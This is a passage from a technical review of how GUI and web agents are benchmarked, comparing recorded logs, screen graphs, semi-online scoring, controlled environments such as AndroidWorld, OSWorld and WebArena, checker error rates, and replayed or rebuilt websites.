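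Im and colleagues describe the result as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. This figure measures how close the two overall pass rates are (34.0% is about 5% higher than 32.3% in relative terms), not how often evaluation against the log matched the human verdict on the same task. Evaluation against the log could pass entirely the wrong tasks and still score 100% on this measure, as long as it passed the right number of them.

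They attribute the overestimate to annotators, who tend to record the shortest route. An agent that picks a valid but longer branch returns immediately to the short route and skips the extra steps it would have faced on a phone. This is plausible, and the hotel example shows how it can happen, but it cannot fully explain the overestimate, because the single-path log also overestimates on these screens and accepts no branches. With only 16 such tasks, the single-path log's excess is about two tasks and the multi-branch log's is about five, so chance may explain some of it.

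The weakness matters more for the full benchmark than for the part that Im and colleagues validated. AndroidWorld's apps are relatively simple, and tasks with crowded screens make up 15% of the validated set but 42% of all MobiBench tasks. If the errors in the table carried over unchanged, an agent with a 25% success rate as judged by people would score about 36% on the full benchmark. That projection depends heavily on 16 tasks, but nobody has tested the method on the crowded commercial apps that are the main reason to use a log.

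The comparison also involved only one agent, so it provides no evidence about ranking. MobiBench's other results suggest that the repair can change the size of one model's lead over another. On the full set of tasks, GPT-4.1 beat the smaller GPT-4.1 mini by 10.0 percentage points on the multi-branch log (42.7% against 32.7%) and by 4.3 points on the single-path version (27.4% against 23.0%). There is no online result to show which gap is more accurate.

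### Joining recorded screens into a graph

A multi-branch log accepts a different action but does not show the agent where that action leads. A graph can. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, recorded 21 Chinese phone apps as a directed graph

*G* = (*V*, *E*)

where each node in *V* is a screen state and each edge in *E* is a triple (*N*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ, *a*), meaning that action *a* leads from node *N*ᵢ to node *N*ⱼ. A click edge stores a rectangle, and any click inside that rectangle follows the edge. This gives the evaluator a recorded, partial version of the transition function *T*. Every task begins at the same home screen. The agent acts, the program looks up the matching edge and returns a screenshot of the next node, and so on until the agent stops.

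The graph contains 175 tasks, 101 of which involve more than one app, and the shortest solutions average about 13 steps. Each task has at least two correct routes and several typical wrong turns. Song and colleagues mark certain nodes as milestones. An agent succeeds at a task when it reaches all of the task's milestones, whatever path it takes between them. The completion rate is the share of milestones it reaches.

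The screenshots were collected in two ways. For four popular apps, one vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) identified the buttons and links on each shallow page, and another operated them one by one, which produced 6,300 screenshots. For long tasks, people worked through several solutions on real phones and took a screenshot at each step, which added 1,343. A model then filled in the action between each pair of screenshots, and people checked the result.

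Many of these screenshots show the same page, so the builders have to merge them. If they fail to merge two copies of a page, an agent that arrives at one copy cannot continue along routes recorded from the other. If they merge different pages, the agent can reach a state without taking the actions that lead to it. Song and colleagues first used a language model to describe each screenshot and picked out pairs with similar descriptions. They then used a vision-language model to determine whether an action separates the two. A shopping page before and after a tap on "Add to Cart" may look almost identical, but the tap has changed the state, so these become separate nodes. Two views of a home page with different recommended products stay in one node, and the program shows one of the stored screenshots at random. After manual checks and the removal of near-duplicates, 1,989 screenshots remained.

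In a graph, the agent can turn back after a mistake, so a developer can test whether it recovers. When Song and colleagues added a module that reflects on past errors to the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, success on ColorBench, which uses graphs, rose from 17.1% to 25.1%, a gain of 14 tasks. On MobiBench, which uses multi-branch logs, a reflection module lowered GPT-4.1's score from 42.7% to 38.2%. That module could only revise an action before the program scored it, and it spoiled 127 correct actions while fixing 80 wrong ones. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and modules differ, but a graph, unlike a multi-branch log, lets an agent benefit from noticing an error one step late.

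An agent may also take an action that no edge covers. Song and colleagues give no rule for this case, so an evaluator who builds a graph has to choose one. Ending the attempt makes the graph as strict as an ordinary log. Showing the same screen again, as if a click had failed to register, gives the agent another chance but may trap it in a loop if it keeps trying a route that would have worked on a phone. Either choice can affect the result even when such actions are rare. If the graph covers 97% of an agent's choices, the agent has only a 67% chance of staying inside it for 13 steps.

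Song and colleagues argue that coverage is feasible because the models they tested chose an average of only 1.9 different actions per screen, not counting the back and home buttons and the command to open an app. But they counted these actions during attempts inside the graph, where agents could reach only recorded screens. They also let models attempt the tasks during construction and added the models' wrong clicks as new branches. They regard this as a strength because it fits the environment to the models under test. It also means that a new agent with different habits is more likely to take an action with no matching edge in the graph than the agents that helped to shape it. An evaluator should report how often this happens for each agent, and treat a comparison with caution if the rates differ much.

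The evidence that ColorBench resembles a real phone is thin. Song and colleagues ran a subset of the tasks on devices and published ten failures, with the reason for each in both settings. In about half of them the reasons are similar, as when the agent never found the button for sharing a shop's page. In others they differ. On one task, the agent clicked an advertisement on the phone but failed to search for food on the graph. Because the list includes only failures, it also can't show whether an agent passes some tasks on the graph but fails them on a phone. Song and colleagues don't report how well results in the two settings correlate.

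*ElderBench* uses graphs for only 119 of its 249 tasks. The tasks come from interviews with 28 older adults, whose requests are often indirect ("The sound is too low, I cannot hear it"). Agents attempt the other 130 tasks in live apps, where a model judge decides whether they succeeded. The judge agreed with a human check on 121 of one agent's 130 attempts (93.1%). The 119 tasks with graphs involve five apps for payment, communication, ride-hailing, shopping and travel. For these, a program scores agents against task graphs made from human demonstrations.

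Dividing the tasks this way is sensible, but it doesn't test whether the graphs are accurate. The designers assigned tasks to the two groups by privacy and stability rather than at random, so a difference between an agent's live and graph scores may come from the tasks. Running even a small sample of the safer tasks both live and on graphs would have given an estimate of the graphs' error.

### Keeping the agent's own history

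Another fault of both multi-branch and ordinary logs is that they replace the agent's own history with a recorded one. Many agents write out reasoning before each action and reread it later. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to copy transactions from a picture of a receipt into a text file. The agent in *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) noted the date, item and price in its reasoning and typed them into the file later. On an ordinary log, the program would have replaced that reasoning with a list of the demonstrator's clicks, and the agent would have lost the price.

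Lu and colleagues propose a score called Semi-Online Performance, or SOP, which runs on AndroidControl's recorded test tasks. The agent starts at the first recorded screen. As long as its action matches the recorded one, the program shows the next recorded screen and leaves the agent's own action and reasoning in the history. The first mismatch ends the attempt. If the agent completes *s*ᵢ of the *t*ᵢ steps in task *i*, then over *N* tasks

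progress = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ

and task success is the share of tasks with *s*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ. The overall SOP score is the average of the two. It still accepts only one recorded path, so it still fails valid alternatives. UI-S1-7B, one of the agents that Lu and colleagues trained, completes 16.3% of tasks on SOP and 34.0% on AndroidWorld.

The method in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning*, called SOEval, continues after a mismatch. Let *o*ₜ be the recorded screen at step *t*, *a*ₜ the recorded action, *â*ₜ the agent's action and *r̂*ₜ its reasoning. The program adds to the history

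(*o*ₜ, *â*ₜ, *r̂*ₜ) if *â*ₜ = *a*ₜ

(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) otherwise

so the agent keeps its own notes from the steps it got right and sees the demonstrator's action in place of each step it got wrong. Because every step still receives a mark, SOEval yields a step success rate, and it uses much more of each recording than SOP does. It also puts agents in a situation that would never arise in use, with a history that is partly theirs and partly someone else's.

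Across eight models and five datasets, SOEval raised the average step success rate modestly, by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points. Another experiment, with GUI-Owl-7B, varied how many recorded steps the program replaced with correct steps from the model's own runs. The more steps it replaced, the more often the next action matched, and replacing recent steps helped more than replacing early ones. So an agent does work better from a history of its own steps. Whether scores that allow for this better predict online success is a separate question.

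### Correlations with online success

Both groups plot log scores against success on AndroidWorld and report *R*², the share of the variation in online success that a straight-line fit to the log scores accounts for. Lu and colleagues report 0.934 for SOP and 0.470 for AndroidControl-High, the ordinary step score on the same recordings. The reported *R*² for SOEval is 0.62, compared with 0.48 for ordinary step matching.

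These figures are based on few agents, only six in SOEval's comparison. Lu and colleagues do not state how many agents they compared, but their main results include eleven rows with both an SOP score and an AndroidWorld score. Five of those rows are the same base model before and after different kinds of training. Readers can recalculate the fits from the published numbers.

| Log score | *R*² as published | *R*² recalculated |
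|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.934 | 0.57 on all eleven rows, 0.71 on nine |
| AndroidControl-High | 0.470 | 0.50 on the same nine |
| SOEval | 0.62 on six models | 0.65 without the weakest model |
| Ordinary step matching | 0.48 on six models | 0.67 without the weakest model |

The nine rows are those for which Lu and colleagues give all three scores. On these rows, SOP still predicts online success better than the ordinary score does, but by much less than the two published figures suggest. The line behind the 0.934 was presumably fitted to only some of the agents in the results. Two pairs of agents would be hard to fit on one line. Qwen2.5VL-32B scores almost the same on SOP as the 7B version (14.0 to 13.6) but completes 31.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 22.0%. OS-Genesis-7B scores less than half as much as OS-Atlas-7B on SOP but does better on AndroidWorld.

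The evidence is also partly circular. The two highest SOP scores in the eleven rows belong to agents that Lu and colleagues trained with a method that imitates SOP's procedure, on recordings that include AndroidControl's training set. Those agents improved online, so the training was useful. But they score near the top of both scales, which improves the line's fit, and an agent trained differently may not follow that line.

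SOEval's advantage over ordinary step matching depends on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Step matching ranks it above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, although it completes only 13% of AndroidWorld's tasks and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completes 52%. SOEval puts these two in the right order but ranks the other agents exactly as step matching does. Without the 3B model, SOEval's *R*² is slightly lower than step matching's. Avoiding such a large error has some value, but one corrected pair is weak evidence that SOEval is better in general.

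Rank correlations lead to the same conclusion. Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the agents, is 0.77 for SOEval and 0.66 for ordinary matching. With six agents, a coefficient must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so both results could be due to chance. The paper recommends treating SOEval as an approximation of online tests rather than a substitute for them.

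For agents limited to 15 steps, the reported relation between AgentNetBench scores and online success is a power law. Such a curve may rank agents correctly, but equal gains on the recorded log do not correspond to equal gains online. The relation also may not hold for other budgets, such as the 100 steps Wang and colleagues allowed their best model when it scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified. How reliably the curve converts a score on the log into an expected success rate depends on how many models support it and how far they lie from it.

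Even a strong correlation across a wide range of agents would not show which of two similar agents is better, which is the comparison developers usually face. Three of SOEval's six models score between 65.9% and 67.0% on AndroidWorld. Their SOEval scores range from 67.4% to 76.2%, and the model with the highest SOEval score has the lowest AndroidWorld score. Developers could reasonably use SOEval scores to discard clearly weak versions of an agent, so that only the rest need online testing.

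### What stays missing

None of these fixes tests whether an agent can recover from a mistake that nobody recorded. A wrong action fails the task on MobiBench and ends the attempt on SOP, while SOEval replaces it with the right one. ColorBench lets the agent recover, but only from the wrong screens in its graph. This is a large omission, given how much correcting errors helped the agent in the eight-step example.

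Side effects are also hard to record. Suppose an agent adds the wrong room to a basket, goes back and adds the right one. On a real site, the basket now holds two rooms. In a graph, the back button may lead to a node recorded before the first room was added, so the error disappears. To preserve it, the builders would need a separate copy of every later screen for every possible set of basket contents. Ten settings that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, so a graph can represent only a few changes that its builders thought important. A working app keeps track of such changes by storing its data.

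Finally, a recorded screen does not change while the agent decides what to do. On a phone, the page may still be loading when the agent taps, a notification may cover the button, or the session may expire while a slow model is reasoning. Im and colleagues list crashes, pop-ups and advertisements among the events that static data cannot reproduce. ColorBench's random choice of screenshot varies what a page contains but not when it appears. Replaying a site's recorded network traffic to a real browser restores some of this behaviour, but testing how well an agent copes with delays and interruptions requires running software.

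## Building a controlled environment that resets and checks itself

AndroidWorld is a good example of how a controlled environment works because Rawles and colleagues published outline code for each stage, from setting the starting state to checking the result. It has 116 task templates across 20 Android apps.

### One text message, from set-up to clean-up

In one template, the agent must send a given message to a given number using Simple SMS Messenger. Every attempt runs on an emulated Pixel 6 phone with Android 13. Fixing the operating system version also fixes the built-in apps, such as Settings and Contacts. The other apps come from F-Droid, an open-source app repository, so the evaluator can install a specific version and keep using it. Rawles and colleagues chose only apps that need no login and store their data on the phone, so that no remote server holds data they cannot reset.

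The program then sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, a Sunday. The date doesn't affect the text message task, but in another template the agent must delete all calendar events for a named day of the current week. With the clock fixed, "this Friday" is 20 October in every run.

A random seed, a number that determines a series of random draws, selects the phone number and the message, so two agents tested with the same seed get the same task. The set-up code then empties the phone's message database. Otherwise, an agent that did nothing could pass because of a message left over from an earlier attempt. Other tasks need extra data instead. If the agent has to delete a file, the code creates that file and several others that should survive. If the agent has to list the events on some date, the code adds unrelated events on other dates, so they cannot change the right answer.

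After the agent acts, the program can wait for the screen to settle before it captures the next observation, because a phone takes a moment to respond to a tap. The agent has a step budget, usually twice the number of steps human annotators needed. This budget is part of the definition of success, since an agent that would have finished one step later fails.

When the agent stops, a state checker opens the database in which Android stores text messages and looks for one with the right number and wording. It uses the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool that gives access to a phone's files, databases and settings. The result does not depend on the agent's route or the last screen. Rawles and colleagues argue that such checks last longer than checks of the screen and are easier to reuse, since the same function for finding a file works for both a note-taking app and a music player. For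 a few outcomes that are impractical to check this way, such as a timer that the agent should set but not start, the checker reads the elements on the screen. Finally, clean-up code empties the message database again.

Even this short checker involves a decision about what counts as success. In the published outline, it checks only whether the right message exists, so an agent that first texted the wrong person and then the right one would apparently pass.

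People also have to try the tasks before any agent does. Six volunteers with programming experience found more than 30 bugs during development. Two software engineers later completed 80.0% of the tasks with one try at each, and most of their failures came from misreading the instructions or making small mistakes, such as using the wrong file extension.

### New parameters, different scores

Drawing parameters at random defeats a script that blindly replays old keystrokes, like the one D'Oro and colleagues used on OSWorld, which would, for example, text the wrong number. Doing so also shows how much a score depends on the parameters drawn. Rawles and colleagues ran their agent M3A with GPT-4 Turbo on three seeds, and it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

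They describe this variation as significant, but the three totals are weak evidence that parameters matter. If an agent had a 29% chance of success on each of 116 tasks, its total would vary between runs by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The three totals have a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Rawles and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of five templates with one fixed seed, then 20 times with different seeds. The agent failed at adding an expense and editing a note with the fixed seed but succeeded fairly often at both with varied seeds, and the differences were statistically significant.

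Part of this comes from the expense app, whose form shows the categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" and "Social" are visible immediately, but "Food" is off the edge of the screen, and the agent never discovered that it could scroll. It therefore looks unable to enter expenses at all when the seed selects "Food", while a seed that selects "Housing" hides its failure to scroll. Rawles and colleagues recommend reporting the average over several seeds, although their own main results use one seed, to match other papers. An evaluator comparing two agents should also give both the same seeds, because otherwise one may get easier categories.

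They also tested the agent on one other device, a Pixel 5 with Android 12, where it scored 28.4%, within the range of scores from the three seeds.

### Virtual machines and containers

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on the Ubuntu operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state an evaluator can save as a snapshot and restore later. Restoring the snapshot undoes whatever the agent did, including damage to the operating system.

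The tasks have 302 different starting states, and a snapshot of each would take gigabytes. Xie and colleagues instead restore a shared snapshot, then follow the task's configuration file to download documents, open applications and arrange windows. A task can therefore begin in the middle of someone's work, for example with a half-finished spreadsheet on the screen. When the agent stops, the program may save the open document. A "getter" function then fetches the evidence, such as the spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and an evaluator function compares it with what the task required. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluator functions, compared with the five they count in WebArena.

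Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible by design, often because they ask for a feature the software lacks, and an agent passes them by declaring failure. An agent that declared failure on every task would therefore score about 8%, compared with 12.24% for the best model when OSWorld was released.

WebArena resets websites rather than a whole computer. Each site runs in one or more containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and it uses fewer resources than a virtual machine because it shares the host's operating system. According to the registry entry for AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified*, the containers hold the shop software Magento, the code-hosting platform GitLab, a Reddit-like forum, a copy of Wikipedia and a map service. The evaluator resets a site by deleting its containers and starting new ones from the same images.

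*ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) explains that WebArena checks answers to questions against a reference, by requiring an exact match, looking for required phrases or, optionally, using a language model. For tasks that change something, the checker inspects the page or the database. *Surfer 2* (2025) also lists the final web address as a test and describes a set-up in which five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on the answer.

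| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator runs | An emulated phone | A virtual machine | Websites in containers |
| Tasks | 116 templates with random parameters | 369 fixed tasks | 812 fixed tasks from 241 templates |
| Source of the starting state | Code for each task | Shared snapshot plus a configuration file | Contents of the container image |
| Main evidence of success | Databases, files and settings | Files, settings and browser data | Answer, web address, page or database |
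| Outside services | Avoided by the choice of apps | Some tasks need them | None once installed |

How often the evaluator resets the environment also matters. AndroidWorld and OSWorld prepare a new state for every task. Resetting only once before the whole set, which is tempting with large websites, lets one task affect another. For example, an order that the agent places in one task stays in the shop's database, and a later task may ask how many orders there are. The agent may then fail that question because it completed the earlier task correctly, so its score can depend on the sequence of tasks.

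A controlled environment also stays reproducible only while people can still obtain its parts. *Web$hell* (2026) used the revised version of WebArena's 812 tasks but reports results on only 789, because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia files and had to drop 23 tasks.

### What a reset does not fix

One OSWorld task asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up code presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor to the ninth line. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that this works only if the word processor has finished loading, the document is open, and the cursor is on the first line. If the window appears a moment late, the keystrokes are lost. A checker that expects the picture on line nine would then fail an agent that correctly inserted it at the cursor.

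The snapshot was identical each time, but the machine's speed varied, and XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, reports that scores came to depend on the hardware. On one cloud service, the office software took a minute to open at first launch. The maintainers made the set-up wait for each file to open before continuing, and tuned the remaining pauses for different types of machine. Evaluators can also check the starting state before the agent's first step. If the cursor is on the wrong line, they should repeat the attempt rather than count it as the agent's failure.

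Some state lies outside the virtual machine. Eight OSWorld tasks use Google Drive, and their set-up can fail when the machine's network address changes. Xie and colleagues allow evaluators to leave these tasks out, so published scores may be percentages of either 369 or 361 tasks. About a tenth of OSWorld tasks rely on live web data.

The agent's own answers also vary, as they do on recorded logs. Rawles and colleagues found that M3A's results differed between runs with the same seed, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. One different tap early on can lead to different screens for the rest of the attempt, so a single run is only one sample of the agent's performance, even in a perfectly reset environment.

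Most evaluators also reach commercial models through an API, a connection to a service that the model's developer runs. The developer may replace a model without changing its name, or change how it runs, and resetting the phone or desktop can't reverse that. Evaluators should at least record the dates of the runs and the exact version of each model, including any model used for checking. If five copies of GPT-4.1 decide which answers are correct, a change to GPT-4.1 can change the scores of an agent that has stayed the same.

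### The checker as a measuring instrument

A state checker can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a failed attempt that it accepts, and a false failure is a successful attempt that it rejects. Let *p* be the true success rate, *α* the share of failed attempts that the checker passes, and *β* the share of successful attempts that it fails. The reported success rate is then

*q* = (1 − *β*) *p* + *α* (1 − *p*)

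With *p* = 35%, *α* = 2% and *β* = 20%, the benchmark would report 29.3%. If two agents face the same error rates, the difference between their reported scores is

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (1 − *α* − *β*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

so a real lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.8 but stays a lead. Trouble starts when the error rates differ between agents, for example because one writes its answers in a format that the checker does not recognise.

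In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured false failures directly on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 with a memory aid that summarises progress after each step. They tested it with and without written directions for the websites, and with budgets of 15 and 25 steps. People then reviewed every attempt that the checker had failed and overturned a failure only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements.

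| Set-up for GPT-5.5 | Passed by the checker | Passed after review | Successes the checker missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 16% |
| Memory aid, 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 25% |
| Memory aid and directions, 15 steps | 49 | 61 | 20% |
| Memory aid and directions, 25 steps | 51 | 63 | 19% |

The checker missed between a sixth and a quarter of the successes. Some agents had given the right answer in the wrong format, and others had changed the site correctly in a way the final rule did not detect. These errors also made a larger step budget look more harmful than it was. By the checker's count, the agent with only the memory aid completed six fewer tasks when its budget rose from 15 to 25 steps, which might persuade a developer that longer attempts do harm. After the review, the difference was one task.

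Gan and colleagues did not review the passes, so their corrections could only raise a score. If the checker also accepted some bad attempts, the true rates are lower than the reviewed ones. To estimate both kinds of error, an evaluator has to check a random sample of passes as well as failures.

For *WebArena Verified* (2025), auditors reviewed all 812 tasks in the benchmark, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that did not fit their tasks. The old checker often searched the agent's answer for a piece of text, which can accept "15 orders" when the right number is 5. The new checker compares values by type. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly order counts and writes "Jan" for one month and "March" for another. The new checker converts both to a standard form before comparing them with the expected answer, so it does not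 count the inconsistent abbreviations as errors.

Agents must also state in a fixed format whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. This prevents a false pass that the old rules allowed on some tasks, where an agent that had to look something up could pass by reaching the right page without reporting what was on it. For tasks that change a site, the new checks verify the change on the server side. The evaluator keeps a record of the traffic between browser and server, so anyone can rescore an old attempt without restarting the websites. The new version uses no model judge. Each result carries a checksum, a short code that shows whether the tasks or the checking program have changed.

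*WebArena Verified* reports that false failures fell by approximately 11% for one agent, the only one for which it gives a figure. If this means 11% of the false failures, the gain is modest. An agent wrongly failed on 80 tasks by the old checker would recover about nine of them, or about one percentage point of its score on the 812 tasks. Repairing the checker can also lower scores, because stricter checks remove false passes, so the change in an agent's total score does not show how many verdicts were corrected.

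OSWorld's checkers also reject correct results and accept wrong ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had one reviewer classify every task and a second check a random sample, and concluded that about 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its checker also requires a noon pick-up, which isn't in the instruction. Another is to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, but its checker accepts any lower value, even an unreadable 10%. In a third, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong.

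That review covered OSWorld after its maintainers' large round of repairs in 2025. Errors at this rate matter most when agents' scores are close. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) lists published OSWorld scores of 75.0%, 73.1% and 72.5% for three leading models of the time. Faults in a tenth of the tasks could easily change their order.

### Testing the checkers

Wei and colleagues respond to this problem by testing checkers as thoroughly as other software. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of seven checks per task. For each application, a coding agent first finds which parts of its state a program can read and how, for example through a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or a saved file. The agent then writes the checking commands and tests them on cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

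A second round of tests uses real attempts by a capable agent at about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application. A language model judges the outcome criterion by criterion, and the program compares its verdicts with the checker's. Where the checker is at fault, the system may rewrite the checker but not the saved final state or the goal of the task. In 450 such attempts, the two verdicts differed on at least one criterion in 159. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, about one in six of all attempts, although it had already passed the first round of tests. The system repaired the checker in 68 of those 76 cases.

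Wei and colleagues tested the repaired checkers against human judgments of 120 finished attempts. The checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts, and a model judge agreed on 95. The model judge tended to miss errors that are tiny on the screen. For example, it missed cases where two values were typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of neighbouring cells, which a program can detect immediately by reading the file.

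Most of this advantage came from debugging the checkers rather than from using code. Before the repairs, the checkers agreed with people on 85.2% of the same attempts, or about 102 of 120, which is only seven more than the judge. The comparison also favored code because Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 generated tasks that a program could not reliably check in some respect, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visually connects two boxes. Tasks whose success depends on appearance still need a model or a person to check them.

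### What a pass leaves out

Even an accurate check of the final state may not show that an agent has the skill the evaluator wants to test. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal, a text window for typing commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the expected clicking with typed commands and short Python programs. For example, an agent can use a few lines of code to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the values above them.

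Tasks that an agent can complete through the terminal are suitable for testing whether it can get work done on a computer, and Epoch AI considers them appropriate for a broad test. They are a problem when the benchmark is used to show that an agent can operate a graphical interface, because a model could improve on nearly half of the benchmark mainly by becoming a better programmer. An evaluator interested in the interface should disable the terminal or report these tasks separately.

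A check of the final state also gives a direct attempt and a roundabout one the same score if both succeed. For *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues recorded 3,718 attempts by eleven models in phone apps and compared each step with a map of the app's screens. Of the successful attempts, 51.24% included a detour or a loop. Models labelled most of the steps, and human experts checked a sample. Many of the detours were probably harmless, but a user would care about any that opened private messages or changed a setting.

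Full control of the software also allows a more detailed record. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites in which every click passes through an explicit model of the site's state, so the program logs exactly what the agent opened, searched for and changed. Three small agents completed 34% to 37% of the tasks. The logs showed that UI-TARS-1.5-7B found the right item more often than GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%) but completed the task less often after finding it (73.9% against 78.6%), so their developers would need to fix different problems. Nobody has to annotate the attempts to get this diagnosis.

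### Realism and control

The main objection to controlled environments is that they contain the software that was easiest to control. AndroidWorld leaves out apps that need a login, including most banking, shopping and messaging services. Its open-source apps also have few of the adverts and promotional pop-ups common in commercial apps. WebArena has a handful of sites, and OSWorld uses Ubuntu and LibreOffice, whereas most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office.

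Rawles and colleagues answer that open-source apps are often harder to use because they are less polished. In one app, their agent kept looking for a button to delete all notes, which a popular app might well have had. This is a fair point about single steps, but it does not address crowded screens, which are much less common in AndroidWorld than in MobiBench as a whole. An agent that copes with unpolished apps may not cope with crowded screens.

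Scores do not carry over reliably even between controlled desktops. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld and 68.3% on OpenComputer, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. OpenComputer's tasks may be harder for small models, or GUI-Owl's training may have fitted it too closely to OSWorld. Either way, its OSWorld score was a poor predictor of how it would handle unfamiliar applications.

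Controlled environments are still useful because evaluators often want to know what caused a difference, which requires holding everything else constant. Gan and colleagues ran the same 165 tasks with and without written directions. At 25 steps, the directions turned 20 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures. Because tasks changed both ways, the net gain of six could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). On live websites, changes to the sites could have caused some of those 34 differences, and nobody could have separated them from the effect of the directions.

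Control also allows evaluators to add realism one piece at a time. Websites in containers behave predictably on a stable network, whereas real connections and servers fail. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues simulate common failures with a tool that sits between the agent and the website. Success rates dropped significantly on WebArena and two other benchmarks, which shows that the original scores had overstated how well the agents would do on an unreliable connection. But the experiment could isolate the effect of those failures only because the tool added them to tests that otherwise stayed the same.

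A result from a controlled environment is therefore good evidence that one version of an agent beats another on the tasks tested, provided the checker applies the same criteria to both. It is much weaker evidence of how often either version would succeed on a commercial site with a login page, a crowded layout and a server that sometimes fails.

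## Copying real websites and services so that they can be replayed

Evaluators can copy commercial software to test agents on it in a controlled environment. Some research groups record what a website sends to the browser and play it back, while others rebuild the site as new software. For agents that search or call tools, evaluators can use frozen document collections and simulated services. All of these provide a fixed starting point, but few of their designers have compared agents' scores on the copy with scores on the original.

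### Recording a site's network traffic

A browser builds a page from the responses to many requests for text, images, data and scripts. An evaluator can save each request with its response, disconnect the network, and answer the same requests from the saved copies. *World of Bits* (2017) used this method for simple tasks. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) automated it and applied it to thousands of real websites, mainly to train agents.

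A replayed site can do more than a graph of recorded screens because the site's scripts still run. If a date picker works entirely inside the browser, the agent can open months that nobody opened during the recording. An action depends on the recording only when it needs something from the server.

The main difficulty is recognising a request that comes back slightly changed. In this invented example, a browser repeats a recorded hotel search one day later:

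| Part of the request | When recorded | During replay | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | legoland | legoland | Compare |
| Check-in | 2026-10-30 | 2026-10-30 | Compare |
| Check-out | 2026-11-02 | 2026-11-02 | Compare |
| Time sent | 1778500000 | 1778586400 | Ignore |
| Session token | a91f | 7c02 | Ignore |

The search is the same, but the time and the session token (a code that identifies one visit) have changed. An exact comparison with the recorded requests therefore finds no match, and the page shows no hotels even though the right response was saved.

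Weblica repairs such failures automatically. A vision-language model first carries out a task on the real site while the system records every request in full. The system then replays the session, lists the requests that failed to match, and finds the most similar recorded request for each. Here the closest one differs only in the time and the token, so the system writes a rule for this site that ignores both. It now files the response under the hotel and the dates alone, and the search finds it. For requests that do not affect the task, such as visitor statistics, the system makes up a response. It then replays the session with no network connection, and Kar and colleagues keep only sessions in which the agent still completes the task.

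A rule can also ignore too much. If it ignored the check-in date, an agent that chose the wrong night would see the rooms for the right one. The final playback would not reveal this, because the agent in that session chose the right night. Weblica also tries progressively looser matches when a strict one fails, which may add to the risk. Anyone who uses recordings as a test should send some deliberately wrong requests and confirm that none of them brings up the right page.

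A replayed site can return only responses that were recorded. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) replay sites from web archive files in *WARC-Bench*, and their server displays an error when a page needs something missing from the archive. They limit this problem by keeping tasks short, such as setting a start date or moving a slider, and by reading the result from the page. They also had to choose sites they could record, since sites that block robots often cannot be archived.

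Like a graph of recorded screens, a replay does not keep track of what the agent has put in a shopping basket. For tasks that change something on a site, Kar and colleagues therefore had a coding agent write about 2,800 new websites, which save changes in the browser but do not copy particular sites.

Results from *WARC-Bench* suggest that invented pages seem to inflate some agents' scores much more than others'. On its development tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 44.0% on invented pages and 26.6% on recordings of real ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell only from 84.3% to 81.7%. However, the tasks differed between the two sets, and only 60 of them used real pages.

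Kar and colleagues do not compare scores on their recordings with scores on the live sites. They show that one agent could finish each of the roughly 15,600 tasks they kept, so the collection favours agents that browse as that one did. This matters less for training, and they test the trained agents on live sites. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) also train on Weblica's recordings, and they report a score of 39.1% on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web.

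### Rebuilding a site as working code

A rebuilt site can store what the agent does. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 sites, including Airbnb, Uber and United Airlines, with 112 tasks. Prices, messages and dates are fixed, the agent starts out logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. Each replica keeps its state in the browser's local storage. A checker finds what changed in that storage during the attempt and compares the changes with a list of required ones. Evaluators can also switch on faults that they could not arrange on the real site, such as a failed ride booking.

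The replicas respond only to actions that their builders programmed. People completed 96% of the tasks within three minutes each, so almost all of them are solvable. Garg and colleagues do not compare agents' scores on the replicas with scores on the original sites. In WAREX, Kara and colleagues used REAL's model judge because it was more accurate than the check of local storage, so access to the stored state did not guarantee a good checker.

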